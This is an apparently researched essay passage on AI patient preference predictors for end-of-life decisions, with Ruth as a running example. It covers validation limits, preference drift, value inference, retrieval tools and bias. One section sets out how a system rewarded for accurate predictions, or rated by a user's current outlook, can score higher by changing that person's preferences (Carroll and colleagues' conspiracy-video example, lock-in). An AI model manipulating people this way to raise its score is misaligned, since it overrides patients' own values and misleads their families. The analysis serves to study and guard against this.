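Researchers can't avoid this by asking recovered patients to set aside how they feel now and recall what they used to think, because memory is not reliable enough. The Los Angeles Times article *Study questions accuracy of our memory, living wills* describes a study in which Peter Ditto and the memory researcher Elizabeth Loftus asked 401 people over 65 which life-sustaining treatments they would want. A year later, about a third had changed their wishes, and most of those people did not think they had. If recovered patients are similar, many who have changed their minds will sincerely report that they always held their present view.

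### Patients who never answer

When a computer program diagnoses a tumour, a biopsy can show whether it was right. Starke and Jox think no such check is feasible after an end-of-life decision. They later helped to build a preference predictor, but they scored it against survey answers, which do not provide that check. They also point out that a prediction can match a patient's wishes by chance. Even if Ruth woke up and confirmed the prediction about her, that would be weak evidence that it reflected anything about her, since a coin toss would be right half the time.

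A hospital could try to get round this by testing a predictor on many patients. Suppose it tests one on 1,000 patients without capacity. Four hundred recover, and 320 of them (80 per cent) confirm the prediction. The other 600 die or never regain capacity. The predictor's accuracy across all 1,000 patients could then be anywhere from 32 per cent (320 patients), if it was wrong about all 600, to 92 per cent (920 patients), if it was right about all of them.

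Studying more patients would not narrow the range. With 100,000 patients and the same recovery rate, it would still run from 32 to 92 per cent, because its width equals the share of patients who never answer. The range is also correct only if every recovered patient accurately reports what she would have said. If 40 of the 400 are mistaken, the predictor could have been right about anywhere from 280 to 360 of them, and the overall range widens to between 28 and 96 per cent.

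The hospital could report 80 per cent for everyone if it assumed that the predictor did equally well on the patients who never answered, but that assumption is risky. Patients who recover were probably less ill to begin with, and the decision itself affects who recovers. If doctors follow the predictions, most patients predicted to refuse life-sustaining treatment will die, so nearly all the confirmations will come from patients predicted to accept it. The hospital might learn how often "accept" was correct but almost nothing about "refuse", and a mistaken "refuse" can end the life of someone who wanted to live.

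Wilkinson and colleagues describe the same asymmetry in evidence about later approval. If Hannah had died after refusing the transplant, nobody could have found out whether she would have come to regret the refusal.

The problem is worst for unrepresented patients, who cannot communicate and have no surrogate. Moin told Belanger that hospitals would probably want to use AI predictions for these patients, but that "you'll never be able to know what the so-called ground truth is". Without it, nobody could measure how well the system performed on them or whether it was biased. "Never" is slightly too strong, because an unrepresented man with delirium may recover within a week and speak for himself. But many will not recover, and they have no relative who could produce a letter or remember a conversation that would show a prediction to be wrong.

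Moin complained that developers train medical AI on "convenient ground truths". A survey of healthy volunteers and a follow-up of trauma patients who went home to their families are both convenient in this sense. A system could look accurate when tested against either, and we would still know little about how it would do for an elderly man who arrived alone and never woke.

### Noise or a change of mind

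When someone answers the same question differently the second time, she may have changed her mind, or she may have held the same view throughout and expressed it badly once. Which of these is true affects what counts as the correct answer, and therefore the highest accuracy a predictor could reach.

Suppose researchers ask people whether they would want a feeding tube, ask again a year later, and find that 82 per cent repeat their answer. One explanation is that everyone has a fixed view, but their answers match it only 90 per cent of the time because they are sometimes tired, gloomy or confused by the wording. Both answers would then match the view 81 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both would miss it 1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so they would agree 82 per cent of the time. The experiment in *Current negative mood encourages changes in end-of-life treatment decisions* suggests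 that some such noise exists.

The other explanation is that people report their views without error, and 18 per cent of them switch each year. Agreement after one year is again 82 per cent. But after two years, a person's answer matches her original one only if she never switched or switched twice, which happens about 70 per cent of the time (0.82 × 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.18).

| | Noise around a fixed view | Real switches |
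|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the first and second answers | 82% | 82% |
| Agreement between the first and third answers | 82% | 70% |
| People who changed at the second round and changed back at the third | 50% | 18% |
| Score on the second answers for a predictor that knows everyone's view at the first round | 90% | 82% |

Telling these explanations apart requires a third round of questions, because they imply different rates of agreement between the first and third answers. The explanations could also each be partly true. For example, if 76 per cent of third answers matched the first, that would fit a population in which each answer matches the person's current view about 94 per cent of the time and about 9 per cent of people switch views each year.

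The difference would matter a great deal to Ruth's sister. If people's answers vary only because of noise, a statement from five years ago is as good a guide as one from last week. If 18 per cent of people really change their answer every year, an answer from five years ago matches the present one only about 55 per cent of the time.

It also affects how to read a predictor's score. If people's answers vary randomly around a fixed view, a predictor that always predicted that view could be right 90 per cent of the time, even if people repeat their own answers only 82 per cent of the time. Some researchers divide a model's accuracy by people's own consistency, as in the interview study that reported 85 per cent. On that measure, this predictor would score about 110 per cent (0.90 / 0.82), so 100 per cent is not necessarily the maximum.

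The example simplifies a good deal by treating each slip as independent of the last and switches in either direction as equally likely. Refusals seem to be steadier than acceptances, bad moods can last, and illness can push many people's answers the same way at once. The temporary dip in wishes for treatment that Ditto and his colleagues found after hospital stays does not quite fit either column, and researchers would need more than three rounds to separate it from the rest.

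A person's answer may stay the same for years even if the value behind it changes. Eneslätt and colleagues twice asked older people to choose and rank cards describing end-of-life preferences, and analysed how 12 of them explained their choices. Some chose the same card again but gave different reasons, while others chose a different card although their reasoning was much the same. Some changed their choice because they understood the card differently the second time, or because the issue had since been resolved. A system could predict all these choices correctly and still be wrong about why people made them.

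### Values that behaviour leaves open

A complete record of everything a person does would still leave her values uncertain. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed this for AI systems that try to learn what people want by observing them. They represent a person in two parts. The reward function, R, gives a number to each action in each situation and stands for what she values. The planner, p, turns those values into behaviour and includes all her biases and mistakes. Her behaviour, π, is what she would do in every possible situation:

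p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that an observer already knows a person's policy, π, and can therefore predict everything the person will do. They ask whether the observer can infer the person's reward function, R, from π.

An observer cannot infer a person's values from their behaviour without assumptions about how the person reasons. For any set of values, there is a possible planner that produces the observed behaviour, π, whatever values it is given. That planner and those values together fit the behaviour perfectly, so the behaviour rules out no values.

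Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation, does not help the observer rule out such an absurd planner. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would describe the planner and the values. By that measure, absurd explanations can be very simple. The person might value nothing and just behave as she does. She might want exactly what she does at every moment and never make a mistake. Or she might want the opposite of everything she does and always fail to get it. A program for any of these needs little more than a description of her behaviour.

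A sensible explanation of a patient's behaviour has to specify where she reasons badly and by how much, which probably makes it longer than an absurd one. Reversing both her values and her way of pursuing them gives another explanation that is about as simple and produces the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann prove the results about absurd and reversed explanations for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They argue, but do not prove, that sensible explanations are longer.

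To get any further, an observer needs what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to value and what counts as reasoning well. Nobody can learn these assumptions from observation alone, but people make them constantly, which is why we can understand one another. For example, nobody would suppose that Ruth detested her grandchildren and visited them by mistake every time.

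But people's assumptions agree most in easy cases. Ruth's sister may assume that people usually mean what they write to friends, and conclude from the letter that Ruth was content. Ruth's son may assume that his mother always put on a brave face, and conclude that she still hated depending on others. They can disagree this way while accepting all the same facts about what Ruth wrote and did. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed sides after hearing an argument. A family could easily disagree more than that about what a letter shows.

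The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares the result with two scientific theories that make identical predictions. No data can ever distinguish them, and either works equally well for making predictions. Similarly, if Ruth's sister only wants to know what Ruth would choose, a perfect predictor of Ruth's behaviour would be enough. But if she wants to promote the life Ruth valued, she also needs to know whether contentment or resignation lay behind the letter, because both can produce the same letter but count differently when she decides about the tube.

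This creates a difficulty for Earp and colleagues, who want a P4 to predict what fits a patient's deeper values, even where she would have chosen something else. Tests against people's actual choices would sometimes count a correct prediction as an error. For the patient who regretted her fear of needles, the answer "accept" would fit her values but be marked wrong. Researchers could correct the scoring only by deciding which of her choices expressed her values, which would require normative assumptions.

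Armstrong and Mindermann say their result is no reason for despair, and they hope that a few assumptions plus enough data will reveal the rest. That seems reasonable for many of the things people want. But their result means that a check on someone's values always depends partly on somebody's assumptions, and this would be true of Ruth even if she were well and talking.

### Comparing methods on imagined cases

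In response to the problem of validation, Earp and colleagues argue that researchers can compare relatives, a PPP and a P4 by scoring them on the same imaginary cases, without knowing what any patient who has lost capacity wants. Shalowitz and colleagues explained in 2007 that researchers use imaginary situations because there is "no way to determine" what treatment patients want while they lack capacity.

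It is easier to find out which of two methods is more accurate than to measure how accurate each one is. Suppose relatives score 68 per cent on a set of questions about imagined illness and a P4 scores 80 per cent. Both may be less accurate in real emergencies, but the P4 will still be the better predictor unless its accuracy falls much more than theirs.

Moving from hypothetical scenarios to real cases could change the ranking in either direction. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that relatives do worse in real cases because they must absorb difficult medical facts while stressed and grieving. A computer program doesn't have this difficulty, but a relative at the bedside can consider circumstances that the scenario left out. R. Sean Morrison, the palliative care doctor, told Belanger that decisions about hypothetical scenarios "do not correlate" with decisions people have to make in real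 time. That is hard to believe in general, since someone who refuses blood on religious grounds in a questionnaire will usually refuse it in hospital. But if the correlation is weak for feeding tubes, a higher score on hypothetical cases would be little reason to prefer a P4.

Testing a model may also be circular. People often forecast their own future preferences badly, and Wilkinson and colleagues explain that a model trained on such forecasts and tested on more of them may do well by reproducing people's mistakes. They describe a proposal by Ong and colleagues for a "digital life model", which would use evidence of how similar people actually responded to simulate how someone's outlook might change in different futures. Developers could first try it on lower-stakes events, such as exam results or job outcomes, by recording a prediction and later asking the person how she feels. Success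 would be encouraging, but someone's reaction to losing a job may reveal little about how she would react to losing her speech.

A better test would use people who are about to lose capacity. Earp and colleagues suggest comparing predictions that use only earlier information with what patients say shortly before they lose capacity and, where possible, after they recover. A hospital could do this with patients awaiting heart surgery, some of whom will become delirious afterwards. The day before surgery, it would ask every patient about treatment and have the system predict their answers without seeing them. Once the patients who became delirious had recovered, it could ask them again.

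The hospital would learn how accurately the system predicted patients' answers within days of their losing capacity, and how much illness had changed those answers. Researchers could then estimate how often recovered patients change, which would weaken the premise that a recovered patient may have changed. The results would apply less well to people who lose capacity without warning, as Ruth did, and would not cover patients who never recover.

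### Acting without a check

Doctors routinely act on claims they cannot verify for the patient in front of them. When a patient takes a drug and survives, nobody can observe whether she would have died without it. Her doctor was still justified in prescribing it if more people in a trial survived with the drug than with a placebo. Predictions of treatment preferences have some support of this kind from tests on imagined cases, but it is weaker because the people who answered were not in the patient's condition.

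Some critics, such as Rzepinski and colleagues (quoted by Earp and colleagues), want assurance that a decision will "certainly" be consistent with the patient's preferences. No relative could give that assurance, and even a formal directive leaves some doubt. Wilkinson and colleagues observe that most jurisdictions require only enough confidence about an incapacitated patient's wishes, not absolute certainty.

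Wilkinson and colleagues think that predicting the future preferences of a child who will never have capacity is likely to be inappropriate, partly because nobody could ever verify the prediction for that child. But two of the three, Savulescu and Earp, also defend the P4 for adults, many of whom will never regain capacity. If a prediction had to be verifiable for the individual patient, a P4 for Ruth would be ruled out too. The better reason for caution is that there is so little to predict from. These children have never formed preferences with capacity, and no adult who was once in their position can report what she came to want. Ruth left a remark and a letter, and many people who have recovered from strokes can describe what they wanted.

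The argument also applies to relatives. If Ruth's sister says that Ruth would refuse, all four obstacles to checking her prediction remain, however well she knew Ruth. It would be unfair to reject a P4's prediction as unverifiable but accept the sister's. This does not make either prediction more reliable, but it removes one reason for preferring the sister's.

Earp and colleagues conclude that the difficulty is inherent to incapacity, and that no choice of standard, tool or person can remove it. They are right about the difficulty of knowing what Ruth would have wanted. But a surrogate who relies on an objective account of best interests doesn't need to know that. She does have to find out other things that are hard to check, such as whether Ruth is in pain.

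Writing an advance directive is itself a choice, so doctors can follow a valid and applicable one without first verifying a prediction. They can't check whether the patient would have changed her mind since, but she knew when she wrote it that they might have to act on it without asking her.

### Why ultimate goals are harder to check

The argument shows that when a patient cannot answer, nobody can establish whether a particular prediction about her was correct. It does not show that predictions about patients without capacity can never be tested or justified, because researchers can test how well a method does on imagined cases and on patients they question shortly before those patients lose capacity. For treatment preferences, researchers can estimate how often a method is right about other people. They do not yet have a good way to do this for ultimate goals.

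A treatment preference is comparatively easy to score because a person can state it as a yes or no. If a system predicts that a healthy volunteer would refuse a feeding tube after a severe stroke, and she says she would, it predicted her answer correctly. Researchers could also compare a system's predictions with what volunteers say they want most in life, but those replies can be harder to interpret. Suppose a woman answers "my family" and then turns down a comfortable flat near her children because she would rather live alone by the sea. She may have misdescribed her goal, acted against it, or wanted her family to be happy without needing to be nearby. The researchers would have to choose an interpretation before they could score the prediction, and as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, they could not settle that choice by observing more of her behaviour.

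Recovery is also less informative about ultimate goals. If a patient misremembers whether she would have accepted a tube, researchers can correct her with a note from the day before her operation. But when they ask whether her life is worth living, she will judge it by her current goals, which illness may have altered. A note of her earlier verdict would show that her verdict had changed, but it might not show whether her goals had changed or only her circumstances. Researchers have so seldom measured ultimate goals more than once that they cannot yet separate real change from noise.

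These are differences of degree. A family can be very sure of an ultimate goal that nobody has verified. If a woman gave up a career to spend 40 years caring for a disabled son, and told everyone that she lived for him, her relatives would need a strong reason to doubt her. Any sensible assumptions about how people reason would lead them to the same answer. Ruth's remark and letter leave much more room for disagreement. A P4 might output a 90 per cent probability that Ruth lives above all for her grandchildren, but nobody has a collection of similar predictions about ultimate goals that would show whether nine in ten are right.

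## What a system that represents a patient can claim

A program can print "90 per cent" beside any sentence about Ruth, so its designers have to decide which sentences it may print. They still have time, because no hospital appears to use a preference predictor yet. *Patient preference predictors revisited* reported in October 2025 that none had reached real clinical use in the 18 years since researchers proposed the idea. Ahmad (2025), who hopes to test such models in Seattle, wrote the same month in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* that nobody had deployed one.

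There seems to be no later report of a hospital adopting a preference predictor. The programme for *AI and Human Connection in Serious Illness Care*, a National Academies webinar series in October 2026, lists the kinds of AI now entering this field. The list includes tools that identify patients who might benefit from palliative care, tools that talk to patients, and tools that assist clinicians during appointments, but it does not include preference predictors.

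### Four claims about Ruth

If Ruth's sister asked such a system about the feeding tube, it might answer with any of four claims, which need very different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Can anyone get it for Ruth? |
|---|---|---|
| "She said this on this date" | Her exact words, their date, and whom she was addressing | Yes for the letter, if her friend kept it. For the remark there is only her sister's memory |
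| "People like her usually choose this" | Answers from similar people about a similar condition and treatment | Partly. Researchers could survey stroke survivors, but existing surveys asked about other situations |
| "She would probably choose this" | A record of how often the system is right about individuals, and a decision about which Ruth is choosing | Only a substitute: tests on people who can still answer |
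| "This is what she values" | Evidence from a stated period of her life, and an agreed way to interpret it | The evidence perhaps, but nobody can confirm the interpretation with her |

Ruth's friend can correct the system if it gets the date of the letter wrong, and a statistician can find the mistake if it misreports a survey. But probably nobody will ever know if it wrongly predicts that Ruth would refuse.

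The survey claim also depends on what "like her" means. Ruth is a 71-year-old woman, a stroke survivor and a devoted grandmother. Most people in one of these groups might accept the tube, while most in another might refuse it. The Swiss data behind *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* can support a claim about how older Swiss people answer a question on resuscitation, but not one about feeding tubes after a second stroke.

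Ruth wrote in her letter that her garden and her grandchildren were enough. A summary might turn that into "Ruth was content", then "Ruth values family above independence", and finally "Ruth would accept the tube", though she wrote none of these. If the screen shows only the last claim, Ruth's sister can't see the assumptions added to reach it.

### Unnecessary or unhelpful

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that nobody should want a P4 to claim what a patient would choose. A P4 is supposed to predict the patient's choice accurately and base the prediction on her own expressed values. The second aim distinguishes it from a PPP, which relies on what similar people want. But the patient's records either contain statements that bear on the decision or they don't.

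If they do, the P4 is unnecessary, because her family and doctors could read the statements themselves. They would also learn more that way, because fine-tuning, which adjusts the model to her writing, discards whom she was talking to, when, and whether she was joking.

If the records contain nothing relevant, the P4 is unhelpful, but it will still produce an answer using patterns from its general training. In Marchegiani's example, it might have learned that people who order Chinese food and watch horror films tend to refuse life support, and apply this to a patient who does both. The answer could be right, but it would be based on other people's values. A PPP's answers are too, but at least that is obvious. With a fine-tuned model, nobody can reliably trace an answer to a particular message, so the family can't tell whether it was based on anything the patient wrote.

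Marchegiani thinks conflicting records are the most realistic case. She imagines a woman who has suffered brain damage in a car crash and would be paralysed if she survived. For most of her life she belonged to a church that considered it a sin to withdraw life support from paralysed people. Recently she told a close friend that she had doubts, but she kept repeating the church's view to her family because she feared their judgement. A fine-tuned model would probably reproduce the older view, because she expressed it more often. Earp and colleagues suggest training the model longer on the more important sources, but that wouldn't help, because both views appear in recent private conversations.

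### Showing the patient's own words

Marchegiani's alternative is a patient preference retriever, which searches a patient's records and shows what she wrote. It uses vector search, a way of finding text by its meaning:

1. The software splits the patient's emails, messages and posts into passages. It converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
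2. A clinician types a question, such as whether the patient would want to be kept alive with severe brain damage and little chance of recovery.
3. The software converts the question into numbers too and finds the passages closest to it.
4. It sorts these into statements that favour treatment and statements that count against it.
5. It displays each statement word for word, with its date, its source and a link to the original conversation.
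6. The family and clinicians read the statements and decide how much weight each deserves.

This supports the claim "she said this on this date" well, but the fourth step goes further by sorting the patient's statements into those for and against treatment. In Marchegiani's sample results, an email about not wanting to live "hooked up to machines" reasonably counts against treatment, but so does her registration as an organ donor. An email telling new colleagues that faith was a big part of her life counts in favour. Many organ donors would want every treatment that might save them, and many religious people would refuse some. The sorting relies on what people like her usually think, which is what the retriever was meant to avoid. Listing the statements by date would be safer.

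A search can also miss the most important document. Ruth's letter doesn't mention tubes or hospitals, so a question about feeding tubes might turn up an old complaint about hospital food instead. The search can't find the remark she made at 45 unless her sister has typed it in. Without that remark, the results would make Ruth's views look more settled than they were. Marchegiani accepts that searches can miss things and would warn users, but Ruth's sister would do better to run separate searches on needing help, the first stroke and the grandchildren.

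The main drawback is the loss of privacy, because exact quotations can reveal an affair, a patient's sexual orientation or a friend's secrets. The retriever would show the family of the woman with religious doubts exactly what she had hidden from them. Marchegiani suggests that an impartial person bound by confidentiality could read the results first. That would protect some secrets, but a stranger would then decide which of the patient's words matter.

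### Adding up weak evidence

A defender of the P4 can reply that the dilemma leaves out the many patients who never mentioned treatment but left dozens of small clues. Suppose we initially think Ruth is equally likely to accept or refuse the tube. Her messages contain ten clues, such as irritation at having to ask for lifts, and each is 1.5 times as common among people who would refuse as among people who would accept. If the clues are independent, the odds that she would refuse are about 58 to 1 (1.5¹⁰), a probability of 98 per cent. A retriever would show the ten unremarkable messages to her sister, who might reasonably see nothing in them.

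This is the best reply to Marchegiani, and it shows that evidence can be useful without being decisive. But clues from one person's messages are seldom independent. If all ten come from the same miserable winter, they might be worth no more than two independent clues. The odds of refusal would then be 2.25 to 1, or 69 per cent. Establishing that each clue is 1.5 times as common among people who would refuse also requires the messages and treatment choices of many other people, which nobody seems to have collected.

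Marchegiani could answer that such a prediction is no longer based on Ruth's own values. That objection seems too strict, because Ruth's sister also relies on what people usually mean when she interprets a letter.

The two sides also disagree about how much existing tests show. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp and colleagues cite the study in which a model predicted people's attitudes from interviews. Marchegiani objects that this model had the interview transcript in its prompt, whereas a P4 would be fine-tuned on years of messages because they wouldn't fit in a prompt. This is a fair objection to using the study as evidence for a fine-tuned P4. But a developer could combine the two designs by having a retriever select passages and give them, with their dates, to a model that could cite them in its answer. Much of Marchegiani's argument is about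 fine-tuning, so it has less force against this design.

The cited passages might still have had little effect on the answer, so Ruth's sister should remove the letter and ask again to see whether the answer changes.

### When the statements conflict

For Ruth, a complete retriever would show the remark and the letter with their dates, but not which of them should count. Marchegiani sees this as a strength, because a single answer would hide the conflict. Showing both is certainly more honest than having a P4 answer "accept", since that answer would rest on an undisclosed choice about which period of Ruth's life should count. But with the retriever, her sister would still have to make that choice.

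She might do better to search for facts about Ruth's life instead of opinions about treatment. Messages from the months after the first stroke could show whether Ruth needed someone to dress her or was digging the garden again within weeks, and so whether the letter has any bearing on dependence.

When the conflict remains, a system could give conditional answers: Ruth would probably refuse if her view at 45 governs, and accept if her view at 66 does. Each answer would still be a prediction, but the family could see that they had a moral choice to make.

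### Asking while the patient can answer

The easiest way to check a prediction is to show it to the patient before she loses capacity. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* credits Ballantyne and Style with the idea that a P4 could draft a directive for the patient to edit or approve. Diaz Milian and Bhattacharyya, in *Beyond presumed autonomy*, propose a similar "P4-assisted living will", in which the patient would consent to the system's use while she had capacity and confirm that the resulting document matched her values.

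If Ruth had corrected and signed such a draft at 67, her doctors would have a statement from her in place of a prediction. This also answers much of Annoni's objection about autonomy, because the patient approves the directive herself. If Ruth had changed six of the system's 20 answers, her sister would also know that it had been wrong about Ruth fairly often, at least on those questions.

A patient may need several attempts to work out what she wants. When Sim and colleagues tested ACPAgent, nine of the 15 participants revised at least one preference over five rounds. After the fourth scenario, one participant sharply lowered their settings for trade-offs over pain and cost, and said that small details in the scenarios could change their choice. Some participants also used the settings to steer the system's reasoning, so not every revision was a change of mind.

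A draft can also influence the person correcting it, as the default option on a form can. Funer and Hempeler warn that AI tools for writing directives may nudge people towards particular choices, oversimplify trade-offs or invent medical information. One precaution is to ask Ruth for her own answer before showing her the draft. Ahmad recommends dated records that patients can review and update, to avoid presenting outdated values as current ones, which he calls the "frozen self" error.

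Funer and Hempeler would put at least as much effort into advance care planning, in which patients discuss their goals with professionals while they still can, as into prediction. They give more moral weight to a deliberate choice than to a prediction, and they cite Mertes's suggestion that making a P4 accurate enough may take more work than helping people write directives. Sharadin, in *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, goes further and favours strong incentives to write directives, such as requiring one before someone can receive publicly subsidised non-emergency care. That would produce many more directives, but people would probably fill in many of them carelessly to get an appointment.

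Some planning tools already exist, with mixed results so far. The DiAD app simulates future states of health to help users think about their goals, and some hospital record systems prompt doctors to start a conversation about planning. Funer and Hempeler acknowledge that many planning programmes have had low uptake, shallow discussions and poor timing, and a review of American planning apps found them limited in quality and scope. Even so, planning would have suited Ruth. She had five years between the letter and the second stroke, and her doctors could have learned more from one conversation about feeding tubes than from any later analysis of her emails.

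### A system that changes the values it records

Asking a patient repeatedly makes predictions easier to check, but it also gives the system opportunities to change her mind. Sharadin points out that a system rewarded only for accurate predictions can improve its score by making people easier to predict. Suppose Ruth is torn and would accept the tube 60 per cent of the times she was asked. The best fixed prediction, "accept", would be right 60 per cent of the time. If years of gently slanted conversations made her refuse 95 per cent of the time, a system that always predicted "refuse" would be right that often. Its developers might take the higher score as proof that it had learned her preferences well.

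Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse this problem mathematically. Most methods for training AI assume that a person has one fixed set of preferences. Carroll and colleagues let them change, partly in response to what the system does:

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that after the system takes action a, the situation changes from s to s′ and the person's outlook from θ to θ′. The outlook includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. A person with outlook θ rates each step R_θ(s, a, s′). She might rate the same step differently if her outlook were different, so the designer has to choose which outlook's ratings count.

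If a system rates each moment by the outlook the person has at that moment, it can raise the total by changing that outlook. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with an invented user, Bob, whom a system could turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the first conspiracy video at −100, but it changes his outlook, and he rates each later one at +100. After three videos the total is +100, higher than if the system had shown him nothing, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead will choose to convert him.

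A system that always judges by a person's original outlook can cause "lock-in", where it keeps that outlook from changing. If it judged everything by Ruth's values at 45, it could score well by keeping her afraid of dependence, even if she would otherwise have outgrown the fear. Retraining it on her views at 66 might not help, because by then she might sincerely repeat the view it had reinforced. Using her final outlook is no safer, because the system could score well by changing her outlook so that she approved of whatever it had done.

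Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each either can reward unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious lets a system act only if the person, under every outlook they could come to hold, would rate the result at least as highly as if the system had done nothing. Often, only doing nothing meets this condition. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) takes this as a sign that caution is not enough and that designers must also decide which changing preferences should count.

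The cautious rule looks attractive, though, for a system that only records Ruth's wishes. Under that rule, the system could remind her to write a directive, which she would probably welcome at both 45 and 66, but it could not argue for or against the tube.

These results come from mathematics and simplified examples, so they don't show that any medical system has changed a patient's values. A P4 built from old records after Ruth lost capacity could not have changed her earlier views. The risk is greatest for a system she consults for years that learns from whether she agrees with it. Developers could avoid training the system on her agreement, and a nurse could occasionally ask her the same questions without it. If her answers to the nurse and the system grew further apart, that would be a warning that the system may be influencing her.

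### Trusting the answer too much

Blumenthal-Barby, Fletcher and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making*, worry that families and doctors would treat a P4's answer as binding. American courts put substituted judgment ahead of best interests, so a prediction of the patient's own choice could seem to settle the matter legally. People facing a painful decision also find a number attractive.

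They describe a woman in intensive care whose children must decide about dialysis. Suppose her children think dialysis would not help her, but a P4 predicts from her old Facebook posts that she would want it. The children know that she liked to appear happy to her friends, and that her life had got worse since she wrote the posts. The prediction gives them another judgment to dispute, and they may feel more guilt if they reject it.

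The way a system presents its answer can make this worse. A P4 might write "Please keep me alive, I'm scared of dying" in Ruth's own style, although she never wrote anything like it. Marchegiani thinks this would distress relatives and make a guess seem authentic. Developers can easily avoid this problem by using neutral language. Ahmad suggests more careful wording: the system gives a 90 per cent probability that comfort care fits the patient's wishes and offers to show the evidence. The offer is helpful, but nobody has the test results that would justify the figure.

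Hospitals also have to decide how much authority to give a prediction. Funer and Hempeler report that Rid and Wendler proposed three roles for a PPP: an aid to discussion, a default that applies unless the surrogate objects, and a stronger default that applies unless there is a compelling reason to think it conflicts with the patient's values. Current evidence supports only the first. Under the stronger default, Ruth's sister would have to argue against a prediction that nobody could check.

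### Whose moral outlook the model carries

Ahmad asks, "Whose moral universe does the model inhabit?" In American hospitals, Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders. He attributes this to historical mistrust and to cultural differences in what people want at the end of life. A model trained on hospital records would predict less often that Black patients would refuse resuscitation. Developers could make it predict refusal equally often for every group, but that might override real differences in values. Without that adjustment, the model might treat the effects of mistrust or poor communication as what patients want. The rates alone don't show which explanation applies to a particular patient.

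A model's outlook also affects which mistakes it tries hardest to avoid. Ahmad argues that wrongly predicting a refusal of resuscitation is worse than wrongly predicting acceptance, because the patient may die, while doctors and families can still review a decision to treat. Developers can build this into a system. If they count a wrong "refuse" as nine times as bad as a wrong "accept", and p is the probability that the patient would refuse, the system should answer "refuse" only when

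9(1 − p) < p, or p > 0.9

If both mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 0.5. Extra caution about death seems right when so little is known about a system's accuracy. But Ruth at 45 might have thought years of unwanted dependence as bad as an early death, so choosing nine is a moral judgment. Ahmad proposes that developers publish a short statement of such judgments with each model.

Asking a model what one patient would prefer can already assume a moral outlook. Ahmad notes that in Confucian ethics a family usually makes these decisions together, so a system might do more good by helping relatives agree than by predicting one person's preference. But a developer who assumed that every Chinese patient wanted this would again be predicting a person's wishes from their group. Ahmad expects models based on a patient's own data to represent minority values better than population models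 do, and they probably would if the patient left enough data.

### Patients with nobody to speak for them

Unrepresented patients have the most to gain from a system that represents patients, because they have no relative to describe their values. Funer and Hempeler report a proposal to give decision-making authority to an "autonomy algorithm" when a patient has no legally authorised surrogate. The algorithm would use medical records and social media to estimate how likely the patient would be to consent.

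Mistakes about these patients are also the hardest to notice. Ahmad adds that medical records often leave out the preferences of marginalised patients, so an unrepresented man's records may contain little that a system can use. The system's answer would then mostly reflect what other people choose, and the hospital should describe it that way.

That information could still be useful. *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* (Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes using AI predictions to improve best-interests decisions. If most people who have lived with a condition find a treatment worthwhile, that is some evidence it would benefit this man, even though nobody knows what he would have chosen. Doctors or an ethics committee could consider that evidence alongside his prognosis and comfort, without presenting the decision as his.

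Before relying on any prediction, the hospital should use the search tools to look for a directive stored elsewhere or for someone who knew him, such as a neighbour whose phone number might be in an old clinic note.

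## Whether AI can say what makes a life worth living

Ruth's sister could describe the prognosis to an AI system and ask whether some years awake but dependent would be worth living, rather than ask it to predict what Ruth would choose. Her question has at least four meanings, and a good answer to one can be a poor answer to another.

| Question | What would count as an answer | What AI could contribute |
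|---|---|---|
| What do people say makes life worth living? | A survey in which people answer in their own words | It could sort the answers, and estimate those of people nobody asked |
| What would Ruth say? | Ruth's own answer at a stated time | It could find what she wrote, or make a prediction that nobody can check now |
| What does make a life worth living? | A true account of what is good for people, with reasons to believe it | It could supply arguments and objections, and perhaps the account itself |
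| What should I live for? | Something the person asking can commit herself to | It could suggest possibilities and say where each might lead |

Suppose a survey found that most people say their families make life worth living. Ruth's sister would know what people say, but not whether they are right or whether Ruth would agree. She has begun to wonder what to do with her own remaining years, and she couldn't tell from the survey whether to spend them on her relatives.

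Language models make these questions easy to confuse, because they learn from what people have written. If a model says that love makes life worth living, it may only be repeating a common opinion, but the sentence reads as a claim about what is true.

A model can also get common opinion wrong. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study in which two older OpenAI models and 940 people rated how moral or immoral 60 situations were. The models' ratings rose and fell with the people's average ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good actions as better than people did and bad actions as worse. A model with this tendency might correctly predict that people care more about family than work but exaggerate the difference.

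### What is good for a person

Philosophers use "well-being" to mean what is ultimately good for someone, rather than merely useful to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* divides theories of well-being into three kinds. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* traces this division to Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* and criticises it.

On a hedonist theory, the best life for someone is the happiest one. Whether the feeding tube would benefit Ruth then depends on how much pleasure and pain the extra years would bring. An AI system would need good evidence about how Ruth feels, which her doctors also find hard to get. The usual objection to hedonism comes from Robert Nozick, who in 1974 imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. Many people say they would refuse to plug into it for life. Ruth would presumably want her grandchildren to visit,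 not just to believe that they were visiting.

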